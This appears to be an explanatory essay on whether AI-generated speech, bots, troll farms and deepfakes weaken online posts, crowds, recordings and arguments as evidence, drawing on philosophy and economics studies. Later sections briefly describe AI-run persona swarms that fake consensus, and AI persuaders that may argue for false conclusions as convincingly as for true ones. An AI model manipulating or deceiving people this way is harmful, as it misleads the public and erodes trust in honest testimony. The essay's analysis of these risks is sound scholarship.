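# Does AI-generated and AI-mediated speech weaken public discourse as evidence?

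## What makes online speech evidence of anything?

People learn most of what they know about distant events from what others write and say, which philosophers call testimony. Social media adds a second source of evidence, the likes, shares and replies that show how other readers took a message. AI systems can now write fluent text, imitate voices and faces, and run accounts that pass for people. Posts and replies can therefore be produced with very little effort, without anyone having witnessed the event or read the message. Whether this weakens public discourse as evidence is partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. Answering it also requires measuring how much of this speech exists, who sees it and what they conclude from it.

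A resident of a river town posts one evening that the river has flooded the high street. The post has four careful paragraphs, with advice on which roads to avoid, and by midnight it has 2,000 approving replies. A reader elsewhere in the country might infer that the flood happened, that many people believe it happened, and that the author cares about the neighbours, since few people would otherwise spend half an hour describing road closures. Any of these conclusions can be wrong even if the others are right. Software could have written the replies to a true report, thousands of real people could have approved a false one, or someone who did see the water could have typed a single line and let an AI system write the four paragraphs.

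### The likelihood ratio

A message's evidential value is how much seeing it should change a reasonable person's confidence in a claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the message if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose it has rained all week, and before opening the app the reader puts the chance of a flood that evening at 5%. If the river does flood, the reader has an 80% chance of coming across a post like this one. If it does not, the chance is 4%, because now and then somebody mistakes a burst water main for the river or reposts an old photograph. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. (The numbers are invented; real readers have to estimate them, usually without noticing that they are doing so.)

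In 1,000 such evenings, the river floods on 50, and the reader sees a post on 40 of those. On the other 950 evenings, the reader sees a post on 38. So 40 of the 78 posts appear on flood evenings, and the probability of a flood, given a post, is about 51%. The calculation is quicker in odds, since prior odds of 1 to 19 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 20 give 20 to 19. The post greatly raises the probability of a flood, from 5% to 51%, but the chance is still only about even because floods are rare. If such posts were equally common on evenings with and without floods, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 5%, however vivid the description.

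The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a general theory of communication on this idea. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) uses a game that the philosopher David Lewis devised in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis 2020) applies this account to video. For this purpose, a signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more likely to be sent when the claim is true than when it is false, which means the likelihood ratio is above 1.

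The condition is deliberately easy to meet. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that an earlier theory by Fred Dretske counted a signal as having content only if it raised the probability of some state of the world to one. Skyrms drops that requirement and defines a signal's content as the whole list of changes it makes to these probabilities, each measured as the binary logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. The flood post is informative even though it does not settle whether there was a flood. It multiplies the probability of a flood by about ten, which is 3.4 on this scale, and roughly halves the probability that there was no flood, which is about −1.

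The ratio depends on where the words appear as well as on the words themselves. Fallis illustrates this with an example about snakes, which Harris (2022) discusses in *Real Fakes*. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright bands, and some harmless king snakes have very similar bands. A coral snake's markings are the same wherever it lives, but they are weaker evidence of venom for a predator in places that also have king snakes, because the bands are fairly common on harmless snakes there. Similarly, two identical posts about a flood can differ in evidential value if one appears where people often fabricate such reports.

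Skyrms's condition concerns the chance that someone sends a signal, but a reader needs to know the chance of seeing it. In a two-person game these are the same. On a social media platform, a feed algorithm, a moderator or the reader's own block list can affect which signals the reader sees, and each can change the ratio even if nobody writes anything false. If a feed promotes alarming posts, the few false reports from dry evenings will reach more people.

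### The message and the crowd around it

The 2,000 replies are a different kind of evidence, which Harris (2023), in *Liars and Trolls and Bots Online*, separates from the content of the post. The content is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the street is under water. The reactions are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good the first-order evidence is, because they show what other people make of it. In this report, "social evidence" means what reactions and numbers show about other people's views.

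Readers do treat online reactions as evidence. Harris cites experiments in which people took likes as signs that the liked content was credible, even though philosophers have pointed out that a like is not straightforwardly an endorsement. In the flood case, the inference has two steps. The replies are evidence that many people believe the report, and their belief is evidence that it is true. The second step is much stronger if the people replying live in the town, because replies from two thousand strangers who found the post moving can show little except that it is moving.

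Social evidence can also mislead when nothing in a post's content is false. Harris gives the example of a photograph of a political candidate with a caption urging people to elect them. The picture makes no factual claim, so it cannot be false, but fake accounts that share it in bulk mislead people about how much support the candidate has. Similarly, a true report of a flooded street with 2,000 bought replies can lead readers to conclude wrongly that 2,000 people are worried about it. Checking the facts in either post would not reveal the problem.

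The boundary is not sharp. The reply "it's in my kitchen" is both a reaction to the post and new testimony about the flood. The care that went into the original four paragraphs is part of their content, but it is evidence about the author.

### What the terms cover

AI-generated speech is text, sound, images or video that an AI system produced, with or without a person directing it. AI-mediated speech is a real person's message that an AI system drafted, edited, translated or suggested. The second term follows *AI-Mediated Communication*, by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, which defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. This definition covers everything from spelling correction to messages written entirely by the system. It excludes voice assistants such as Siri, which do not represent another person,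 and the algorithms that rank a feed.

AI-generated and AI-mediated speech overlap, and the hard cases are those in which a machine does all the writing on a person's behalf. Hancock and colleagues mention a candidate for office who uses a bot to talk with many voters at once. The bot generates every sentence, but the conversation is also AI-mediated because the bot speaks for the candidate, who may never read a word of it. A message from the bot shows that a campaign exists and wants votes about as well as a leaflet does, but it is very weak evidence that the candidate has thought about the voter's problem.

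European Union law groups things differently. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) uses a single phrase, "AI-generated or AI-manipulated text". Judging by Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026), the labelling duty depends more on whether content on matters of public interest was published without human review or editorial control. An article that a machine wrote and an editor checked would then need no label, but it would still be AI-generated speech in the sense used here.

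A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software that can post, reply, share, like and follow much as people do. Many are harmless, such as labelled bots that answer customers' questions for a company. Harris distinguishes bots from trolls, using "troll" for people who post with political aims under invented identities, though the word once meant people who provoke others online for fun. "Cyborg" accounts fall between the two, since a person does some of the posting and a program does the rest. A shopkeeper who schedules automatic posts under the shop's own name is running a borderline social bot of this kind without deceiving anyone.

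In coordinated inauthentic behaviour, people use accounts together while hiding who runs them or that the accounts are connected. This needs no software, though people often confuse it with the use of bots. A 2018 US Justice Department indictment alleged that staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency had created hundreds of accounts and built some of them into fictitious American opinion leaders. Facebook groups that the agency set up organised two opposing protests at the same Islamic centre in Houston. Campaigns can also use software. The Shorenstein Center's *Information Disorder* describes "digital astroturfing", in which people pay for bots and cyborgs to sway online petitions, change search results or boost messages. A harder case is a group of real supporters who agree in a private chat to post the same slogan at noon, each under their own name. Their accounts are genuine, but they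 conceal the agreement, which matters to anyone who counts the posts as separate opinions.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. The same photograph of an old flood is misinformation when a confused resident posts it as tonight's, and becomes disinformation when somebody who knows its date passes it on to cause panic. The line is harder to draw for some producers of fake news who, Harris notes, want advertising revenue and do not seem to mind whether anyone believes the stories. One reply is that they still intend to deceive, since deception brings the traffic, but a publisher could be indifferent to whether readers are deceived. Motive affects the reader's likelihood ratio only indirectly, as a clue to how often such a person posts things that are false.

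### Evidential value and trust

A message's value as evidence is separate from how much people trust it. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations, illustrated here with the flood post.

| | The reader relies on the post | The reader dismisses the post |
|---|---|---|
| **The post is good evidence** | Warranted trust: a resident with a record of accurate reports posts, and the reader avoids the road. | Misplaced distrust: the same resident posts, and the reader assumes it is a bot and drives into the water. |
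| **The post is poor evidence** | Misplaced trust: an account that announces floods in all weathers posts, and the reader cancels a trip. | Warranted distrust: the same account posts, and the reader checks the river gauge instead. |

Both scales are matters of degree, and warranted trust can still lead to a mistake. The reader in the calculation above, whose estimated chance of a flood rises from 5% to 51%, gives the post the right weight, but there is no flood on 38 of the 78 evenings with a post.

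Trust and evidential value can change independently because they depend on different things. Shea and colleagues point out that in the sender–receiver model, a signal's informational content depends only on how likely each state of the world was beforehand and on the sender's rule for matching signals to states, so a receiver who always picks the worst possible act gets signals just as informative as one who always picks the best.

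A fall in trust therefore does not by itself show a fall in reliability. If a survey finds that fewer people believe what they read on social media, the posts may have become less reliable, people may have corrected an earlier excess of trust, or they may have heard a great deal about fakes while the posts stayed much the same. Harris suggests that something like the last of these happened after 2016. A study of the Russian trolls found that they had limited reach and interacted mainly with small numbers of highly partisan users, whereas mainstream news reports about the trolls reached an enormous audience and plausibly lowered trust in what people encounter online. Harris does not measure the reports' effect on trust, but the possibility is enough to show that we cannot infer unreliability from distrust alone. Someone would have to compare flood posts with the river gauge to find out whether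 the posts had become less reliable.

Conversely, reliability can fall while trust holds steady if readers don't notice the fakes. Harris also imagines a user called Tim who has never heard of bots or trolls and meets them regularly. Tim takes them for people and concludes, reasonably given that evidence, that people online are unreliable and unreasonable. His low opinion is warranted for the posts but not for humanity.

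### Human speech before AI

None of this depends on speech having been reliable in the past. Rumours about smallpox and polio vaccines circulated in print long before the internet, and in the 1930s sellers of quack remedies advertised on the radio. In 1938 a radio play about a Martian invasion confused some listeners who tuned in partway and heard what sounded like a reporter at the scene. Spies have long used false identities, and the Internet Research Agency's trolls were human employees.

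Habgood-Coote, in *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, objects to what he calls exceptionalism, the assumption that social media is either uniquely good or uniquely bad for knowledge. Those who think it uniquely bad typically point out that it lacks some virtue of older institutions, such as editorial checking, but ignore what those institutions did badly. Harris similarly concedes that racism and sexism distorted the mainstream press's output for long periods, but still thinks the internet has added a problem, because it mixes authentic reports with counterfeits that are hard to tell apart. It seems most useful, then, to compare the likelihood ratio of a given kind of message now with what it was before, or with that of the sources people would otherwise use.

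Even an honest crowd's agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. Habgood-Coote describes a model in which a group votes on a yes-or-no question and each member has one private piece of evidence. If they vote without seeing each other's choices, the majority is more reliable than the average member. If they vote in turn and see every earlier vote, the group can go badly wrong. Suppose the first two voters happen to have evidence for "yes" and vote that way. The third has evidence for "no", reasonably decides that two pieces outweigh one, and votes "yes". Everyone after that does the same. Although each voter does better by looking at the earlier votes, the group does worse when everyone looks. Replies under a post also arrive one after another, in full view. If 2,000 people reason like the third voter, their approval is no better evidence about the flood than the first two replies were.

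## How do fabricated and copied messages change what a post or a crowd tells us?

The voters who followed one another in Habgood-Coote's model were all honest. Fabricated accounts add messages that would appear whatever the river did. They make any single post weaker evidence, because readers cannot tell which posts are genuine. A crowd is also weaker evidence when its members copy one another, and readers can infer less about an author from a careful message once software can do the careful writing.

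### Dilution

Suppose each honest source in the town reports a flood with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.2 if there is not, and otherwise reports that the street is dry. The reader starts from even odds this time. A flood report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the reader's confidence that there is a flood from 50% to 80%.

Now let a share f of the sources be fabricated accounts that always report a flood. A reader who comes across one source at random sees a flood report with probability f + 0.8(1 − f) if there is a flood and f + 0.2(1 − f) if there is not. The likelihood ratio becomes

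(f + 0.8(1 − f)) / (f + 0.2(1 − f)).

| Share of sources fabricated | Likelihood ratio of a flood report | Confidence in a flood after a flood report | Confidence in a flood after a "dry" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 68% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% | 20% |

Most of the loss in a flood report's value as evidence comes from the first fabricated accounts. When a quarter of the sources are fabricated, the chance of a flood report rises only from 0.80 to 0.85 on a flooded evening but doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 on a dry one.

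The last column never changes because the fabricators never post "dry". Anyone who does is honest, so the report is as strong evidence as it would be without fabrication. Such reports do become rarer, since on a dry evening 80% of sources would post one if all were honest, but only 40% do when half are fabricated. More generally, a message against the fabricators' interest keeps its value as evidence as long as they don't post it.

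*Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024) models an election in which voters are unsure whether the government is competent. Each voter receives one message, either from a genuine source or from a troll farm that wants the government to win. The farm's operator decides how many fake messages to aim at each kind of voter and what they contain. Voters know both decisions but cannot tell which messages are fake. The operator does best by sending good news about the government to the government's opponents and bad news to its supporters.

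A numerical example of flooding shows why. A supporter will vote for the government unless their confidence in its competence falls below 40%. One honest bad report would cut that confidence from 50% to 20%, and the government would lose the vote. If half the supporter's sources are trolls that always post bad reports, a bad report cuts confidence only to 40%, and the government keeps the vote. An opponent will vote for the government only if they are at least 60% confident in its competence, so the trolls among their sources always post good reports. Even when half the sources are trolls, a good report is still just enough to persuade the opponent. If the government is incompetent, good reports reach 60% of these voters instead of 20%.

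So the operator gains votes from people who discount every message correctly. Denter and Ginzburg also find that the operator gains more when the genuine messages are more informative, because the fakes benefit from their credibility. The trolls can even improve the election's outcome. In some cases where genuine messages are only moderately informative, voters would reject any government if there were no trolls, but with trolls they elect the government only if it is competent.

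### Discounting fakes when their number is unknown

A reader who knows what share of sources are fake avoids overconfidence but does not recover the lost information. Suppose an event is as likely as not, and the reader accepts the report of one randomly chosen source. If every source is honest, the reader is right 80% of the time. That falls to 72.5% when a quarter of the sources are fabricated and 65% when half are, because a fabricated report is right only half the time.

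A reader who does not know about the fakes also misjudges the odds. If half the sources are fabricated, this reader is 80% confident in reports that are right 60% of the time. The error in the odds grows with each report, because the reader multiplies them by 4 every time. After three flood reports the reader is 98% sure, when the correct figure is 77%. A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Someone who assumes that half the sources are fake when all of them are honest is only 60% sure after one report, when the correct figure is 80%, and may drive into the water.

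Reading more posts helps only if the reader has some idea how many are fake. Suppose 80% of honest sources report a flood on a flooded evening and 20% on a dry one, while fabricated sources always report one. If half the sources are fabricated, 90% of all sources report a flood on a flooded evening and 60% on a dry one, so a reader who knows the fabricated share can tell which evening it is by checking a hundred posts. A reader who finds that 80% report a flood but doesn't know the fabricated share can't tell, even after reading thousands more posts from the same crowd. An entirely honest crowd would produce that figure on a flooded evening, and a crowd that is three-quarters fabricated would produce it on a dry one (0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.8). The reader needs another kind of evidence, such as the river gauge or some way of checking the accounts.

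Removing messages can have a similar effect to adding them. If somebody deletes every "dry" post, readers see only flood reports, whether or not there was a flood. Harris argues that when moderators control which posts appear, even to remove falsehoods, they can weaken the evidence in the posts that remain.

### Copying

The mathematical case for trusting large groups goes back to a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it applies to a group deciding a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of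 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

The theorem works because independent errors tend to cancel out. People's errors may not be independent even if they can't see each other's votes, since they may all rely on the same evidence. If everyone in the town has seen the same old photograph of a flooded street, they will tend to make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The shared evidence limits how reliable a crowd can be. If that evidence is misleading on one evening in ten, even an infinitely large crowd will be wrong that often.

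One way to express the loss is the effective number of independent voices, meaning how many truly independent opinions a set of correlated messages is worth. For n opinions in which every pair has correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from comparing averages. Suppose residents estimate how deep the water is, and each estimate is typically off by 20 centimetres, some too high and some too low. The average of 1,000 independent estimates would typically be off by about 0.6 centimetres. If each pair of estimates has a correlation r of 0.05, the average is typically off by 4.5 centimetres, about the same as for 20 independent estimates. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 20. Another 9,000 residents with the same correlation would add the equivalent of about a third of one independent estimate. Clemen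 and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

An average of 1,000 correlated estimates is still far better than one resident's guess. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) uses this comparison, calling a crowd wise if combining its members' judgments gives a smaller expected squared error than picking one member at random. The formula also assumes that the estimates are not all wrong in the same direction. If every resident overstates the depth by 30 centimetres, the average will too, however many independent estimates it is equivalent to.

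Correlation between people's judgments is a poor guide to majority votes, because two crowds with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often their majorities are right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a crowd that occasionally repeats a single common answer and otherwise judges independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) analyses a crowd in which each member sometimes copies an opinion leader. The table shows both cases for 1,001 people who, like the leader, are each right 60% of the time.

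| How the answers depend on one another | Correlation between any two people | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 0 | Almost always |
| On 5% of questions everyone repeats one common answer; on the rest everyone judges alone | 0.05 | 98% |
| On every question each person has a 22% chance of copying the same leader | 0.05 | 61% |

The formula gives both correlated crowds an effective size of about 20 independent people. A majority of 19 independent people would be right about 81% of the time, which understates one crowd's accuracy and greatly overstates the other's. In the last row, copying happens on every question. When the leader is wrong, only about 47% of the crowd gets the right answer, so the majority nearly always agrees with the leader. The majority of a thousand people is then only slightly more accurate than one person, even though more than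 three-quarters of them made up their own minds.

A copied opinion can still be evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a follower's agreement adds support only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Jennifer Lackey similarly argued that people who depend on someone else's word can still monitor how reliable that person is, and that their agreement counts when they do. Suppose a neighbour reshares 30% of the true flood reports she sees and 10% of the false ones, perhaps because she looks out of the window first. Her reshare triples the odds of a flood, whereas a reshare from a program that reshares everything doesn't change them.

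Counting accounts does not tell a reader which of these is happening. Identical wording used to be a clue that posts had a common origin, but language models can phrase the same claim in many ways. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about swarms of AI-run personas with lasting identities that pursue a shared aim and adapt to responses with little human direction. They expect people to overestimate how much information such an artificial consensus contains. The effective-number formula would also overcount a swarm whose operator chose the claim without looking at the river. A thousand such personas should count as zero voices on whether there is a flood, though they may be good evidence of what the operator wants people to think.

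### Effort as a signal

A reader of the original flood post might also infer that its author cares about the neighbours, because the post seems to have taken half an hour to write. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain hiring, describes when this kind of inference works.

Suppose a tailored cover letter improves an applicant's prospects by an amount worth $50, and writing one takes effort worth $20 for a strong applicant and $70 for a weak one. Only strong applicants will write tailored letters, so an employer can tell who is strong even if the letters contain no direct evidence of ability. If software cuts the cost to $1 for everyone, all the applicants will send tailored letters, and sending one will no longer be evidence of strength (the likelihood ratio falls to 1). Letters can still separate the two groups after a smaller fall in costs. At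 $10 and $60, for example, weak applicants would still find them not worth writing.

Effort shows sincerity in much the same way, except that the senders differ in what they get out of the message. A list of road closures might take half an hour to write whether or not the author cares, but only an author who cares will think it's worth the time. When the list takes ten seconds, someone who hardly cares may post it too. Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes the same point about institutions such as courts and banks, where many procedures rely on proofs that were informative because they were hard to fake.

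It is hard to measure how much a post's author cares, but job applications are a useful analogue because employers later find out how well the work went. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online contracts. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so even a small clue about quality is valuable.

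Galdin and Silbert's data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added a one-click letter writer in April 2023. The researchers had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each letter addressed the particular job, and they marked down letters that workers had copied from their own earlier applications. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

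In that earlier period, a letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 cut in their bid, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because the same worker's letters scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and among workers who got the job, those with better letters were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

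By the spring of 2024 much of this had gone. Employers valued a letter one standard deviation better only as much as a price cut of about $15. Letters from the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on an AI-written application tended to submit a lower-scoring letter. Scores no longer predicted five-star work. The sample for that result is only 1,659 hires, but it is large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers could not see it. Letter scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

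Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if letters carried no information. In their simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on a model fitted to pre-ChatGPT data, and nobody has observed such a shift directly.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site in the months around the launch of its letter writer. They looked at jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a web programming language, and used a simpler measure of tailoring. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews instead, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. But they found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the five months after the launch, whereas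 wages fall by 5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Five months may be too short for the full effect to appear, or past reviews may have provided some of the information that letters used to give.

Applicants who had not used the tool lost out as well. The link between tailoring and replies fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, which the site could not detect. But employers could not see who had used the tool, so they had reason to discount even a letter that an applicant had carefully written without AI, just as a reader of flood reports has to discount an honest one. Knowing more about how applicants write can partly reverse this. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves once they learned that applicants were using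 language models.

Making writing easier does more harm when the sender is trying to persuade. When the sender only wants to inform, Galdin and Silbert expect it to improve communication, because the same effort can produce a clearer, more complete message. For example, a resident who knows which roads are flooded but struggles to write can use AI to produce a clear list. Readers can no longer tell from the writing how much effort the resident made, but they still learn which roads to avoid.

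## Can recordings and arguments still justify belief when machines can produce them?

A reader who doubts both the flood post and the replies under it may look for evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's word. A video of water in the high street seems to show the flood directly. A good argument also seems to stand on its own, because readers can judge its steps for themselves. Software can now produce convincing videos and arguments, and several philosophers have argued that this makes both weaker reasons for belief.

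### Videos as signals

Deepfakes are realistic recordings made with machine-learning software, usually to show someone doing or saying something they never did or said. Don Fallis bases his argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* on Skyrms's account of how signals carry information. People have trusted video partly because convincing fake footage was slow and expensive to make, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains. Deepfakes make it cheap, so viewers are more likely to come across it. Videos therefore carry less information than they did, including genuine videos if viewers cannot tell them from fakes.

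Suppose a reader has a 60% chance of seeing a convincing video of a flooded high street on an evening when the river floods, and a 1% chance when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60, so a reader who starts out 5% confident that the river has flooded ends up 76% confident after seeing the video. If deepfakes raise the chance of seeing such a video on dry evenings to 6%, the ratio falls to 10 and the reader ends up only 34% confident. This is a loss even for a reader who is never fooled. Fallis points out in *Seeing is not believing* that people lack the time to verify everything and need some sources they can simply trust, but at 34% the reader has to check the river gauge.

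Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes may make false positives more common, but argue that the threat could be negligible. They compare photographs and videos with animal signals, using a model by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. Animal signals can keep working despite considerable imitation. For example, predators still avoid snakes with coral snakes' bands in places with harmless mimics, provided that the mimics are not too common and attacking a real coral snake is dangerous enough.

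This is mainly a disagreement about how many fakes there are. If deepfakes raise the chance of a false flood video only from 1% to 1.1%, the reader still ends at 74%. The right figure will differ between subjects, because people fake some things far more often than others. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, reports that the security firm Deeptrace found 15,000 deepfakes online in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic. The total is long out of date, but if most deepfakes are still pornographic, the overall number is a poor guide to how much to trust a flood video. Fallis is right that deepfakes make video weaker evidence, but his argument does not show by how much.

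### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini is more worried about what deepfakes do to ordinary testimony. She argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop", a check that keeps people honest when they describe events. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Listeners can reasonably rely on what others tell them partly because people who lie or speak carelessly risk their reputations.
2. Recordings increase that risk, since a speaker may later face a tape that contradicts them.
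3. A recording can do this only if viewers need not take anyone's word for what it shows.
4. Once realistic fakes are possible, viewers have to take the word of whoever supplied the recording.

If all this is right, fakes remove the check, and what people say about public events becomes less reliable.

Sometimes a recording directly corrects a false statement, which Rini calls acute correction. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial. He then had to hand over a tape from June 1972 of him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded the interview on her phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his because he only ever heard it through his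 own body, but he soon had to resign.

Rini thinks recordings matter even more for what she calls passive regulation. People speak more carefully about public events because someone might have recorded them, which makes their statements better evidence even when no recording exists. A council official who wants to claim falsely that the flood barrier was closed has to consider that a resident may have filmed it open. If the official can dismiss any such film as a deepfake (the "liar's dividend"), lying becomes safer, and the official's statements become weaker evidence even if nobody fakes a video of the barrier. Rini suspects that false testimony declined significantly once recording became widespread, but she does not measure the decline, so it is hard to say how much of that improvement could be lost.

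Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects the third premise. He argues that people who learn from recordings have always relied on others. Even someone reading a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it. Viewers similarly depend on shared rules about how people may take, edit and present recordings. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed in 2016 that digital editing had made photographs easy to alter without causing a catastrophe. Lopes explained that people who use photographs as evidence treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. On this view, a deceptive deepfake breaks the rules, and video becomes less reliable if enough people break them, but it remains the same kind of evidence.

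This reply has some historical support. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris notes that early photographers doctored pictures to make up for the limits of their equipment, and that Stalin's regime airbrushed his political enemies out of official photographs. Most visual misinformation still consists of "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down footage, lookalikes or real footage with a false caption. Harris concludes that viewers should judge a video much as they judge testimony, by considering who supplied it and in what context. A flood video is strong evidence if it comes from a reputable broadcaster, which is unlikely to show it if there is no flood, but weak evidence if it comes from an anonymous account, however realistic it looks.

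But these rules protect some recordings much better than others. A broadcaster that fakes a flood can lose its audience, but an anonymous account has no reputation to lose. Deepfakes may do the most harm to people who have a genuine recording but no reputation to back it. A tape could let someone with little power contradict someone powerful, as the reporter contradicted Fukuda, without the public having to decide whose word to trust.

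Habgood-Coote also suggests people might check different sources of testimony against one another, so no single kind of evidence has to be the backstop. This works only if the sources are independent, but Harris points out that AI could mass-produce consistent videos of an event that never happened.

### Elections

Rini also warns that deepfakes could throw democratic debate into chaos, and other writers have predicted that they will disrupt elections. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, replies that there is no sign of this. A philosopher and a computer scientist published their worries about the 2020 US presidential election, but deepfakes had no visible effect on it. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination circulated fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a medical adviser whom many Republicans disliked, but half a year later DeSantis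 dropped out and endorsed Trump. An analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries that year found little effect on the results. Cavedon-Taylor doubts that the fakes failed simply because they were too crude, since as early as 2019 criminals cloned a chief executive's voice well enough to steal $243,000 from a British energy company.

His own explanation is that politics in many democracies already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes cannot make it much worse. If so, deepfakes would do more damage in a more truthful political system, which is a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, against making politics more truthful. He calls this view nihilistic. The troll farm in Denter and Ginzburg's model likewise gains more when genuine messages are more informative.

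But elections are a crude test of Rini's argument. So many things decide an election that a moderate effect would be hard to detect, and DeSantis could have lost for many reasons. Rini is also concerned with a slower change, in which public figures gradually learn that they can lie about events without being exposed by a recording. Cavedon-Taylor's cases are evidence against predictions of sudden electoral chaos, but they provide little evidence about whether officials have become less honest.

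### When being convinced is a reason to believe

An argument can be safer to rely on than a recording when readers can check all of it. Someone who has followed every step of a short proof, for example, doesn't need to know who wrote it. But most public arguments also rest on factual claims, such as what a flood barrier costs or how a similar town managed without one, and readers can seldom check these as they read. They have to rely partly on whether the argument as a whole seems convincing.

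*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that AI may take away our justification for doing this. Its argument needs something like these premises:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. These systems may well not be reliably truthful, because of technical difficulties in training them.
3. Finding an argument convincing is a good reason to accept its conclusion only if convincing arguments tend to be sound.

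Where such systems are widely used, convincing arguments may no longer tend to be sound, and people would then lose their justification for beliefs they form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red loses that justification on learning that a red lamp is shining on it, even if the wall is in fact red.

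Persuasive power alone would not make being convinced worthless as evidence that a conclusion is true. If an ordinary advocate convinces 30% of listeners when the conclusion is true and 10% when it is false, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 3. An advocate who convinces 90% and 30% in the same two cases, respectively, is three times as persuasive, but the ratio is still 3. It falls to 1 only if the advocate is equally persuasive either way. So the argument requires evidence both that AI out-persuades people and that it can argue for false conclusions about as persuasively as for true ones.

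### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI trying to persuade them. The table shows how far the humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

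| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. AI seems to have had the advantage because it could supply more information. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than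 three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

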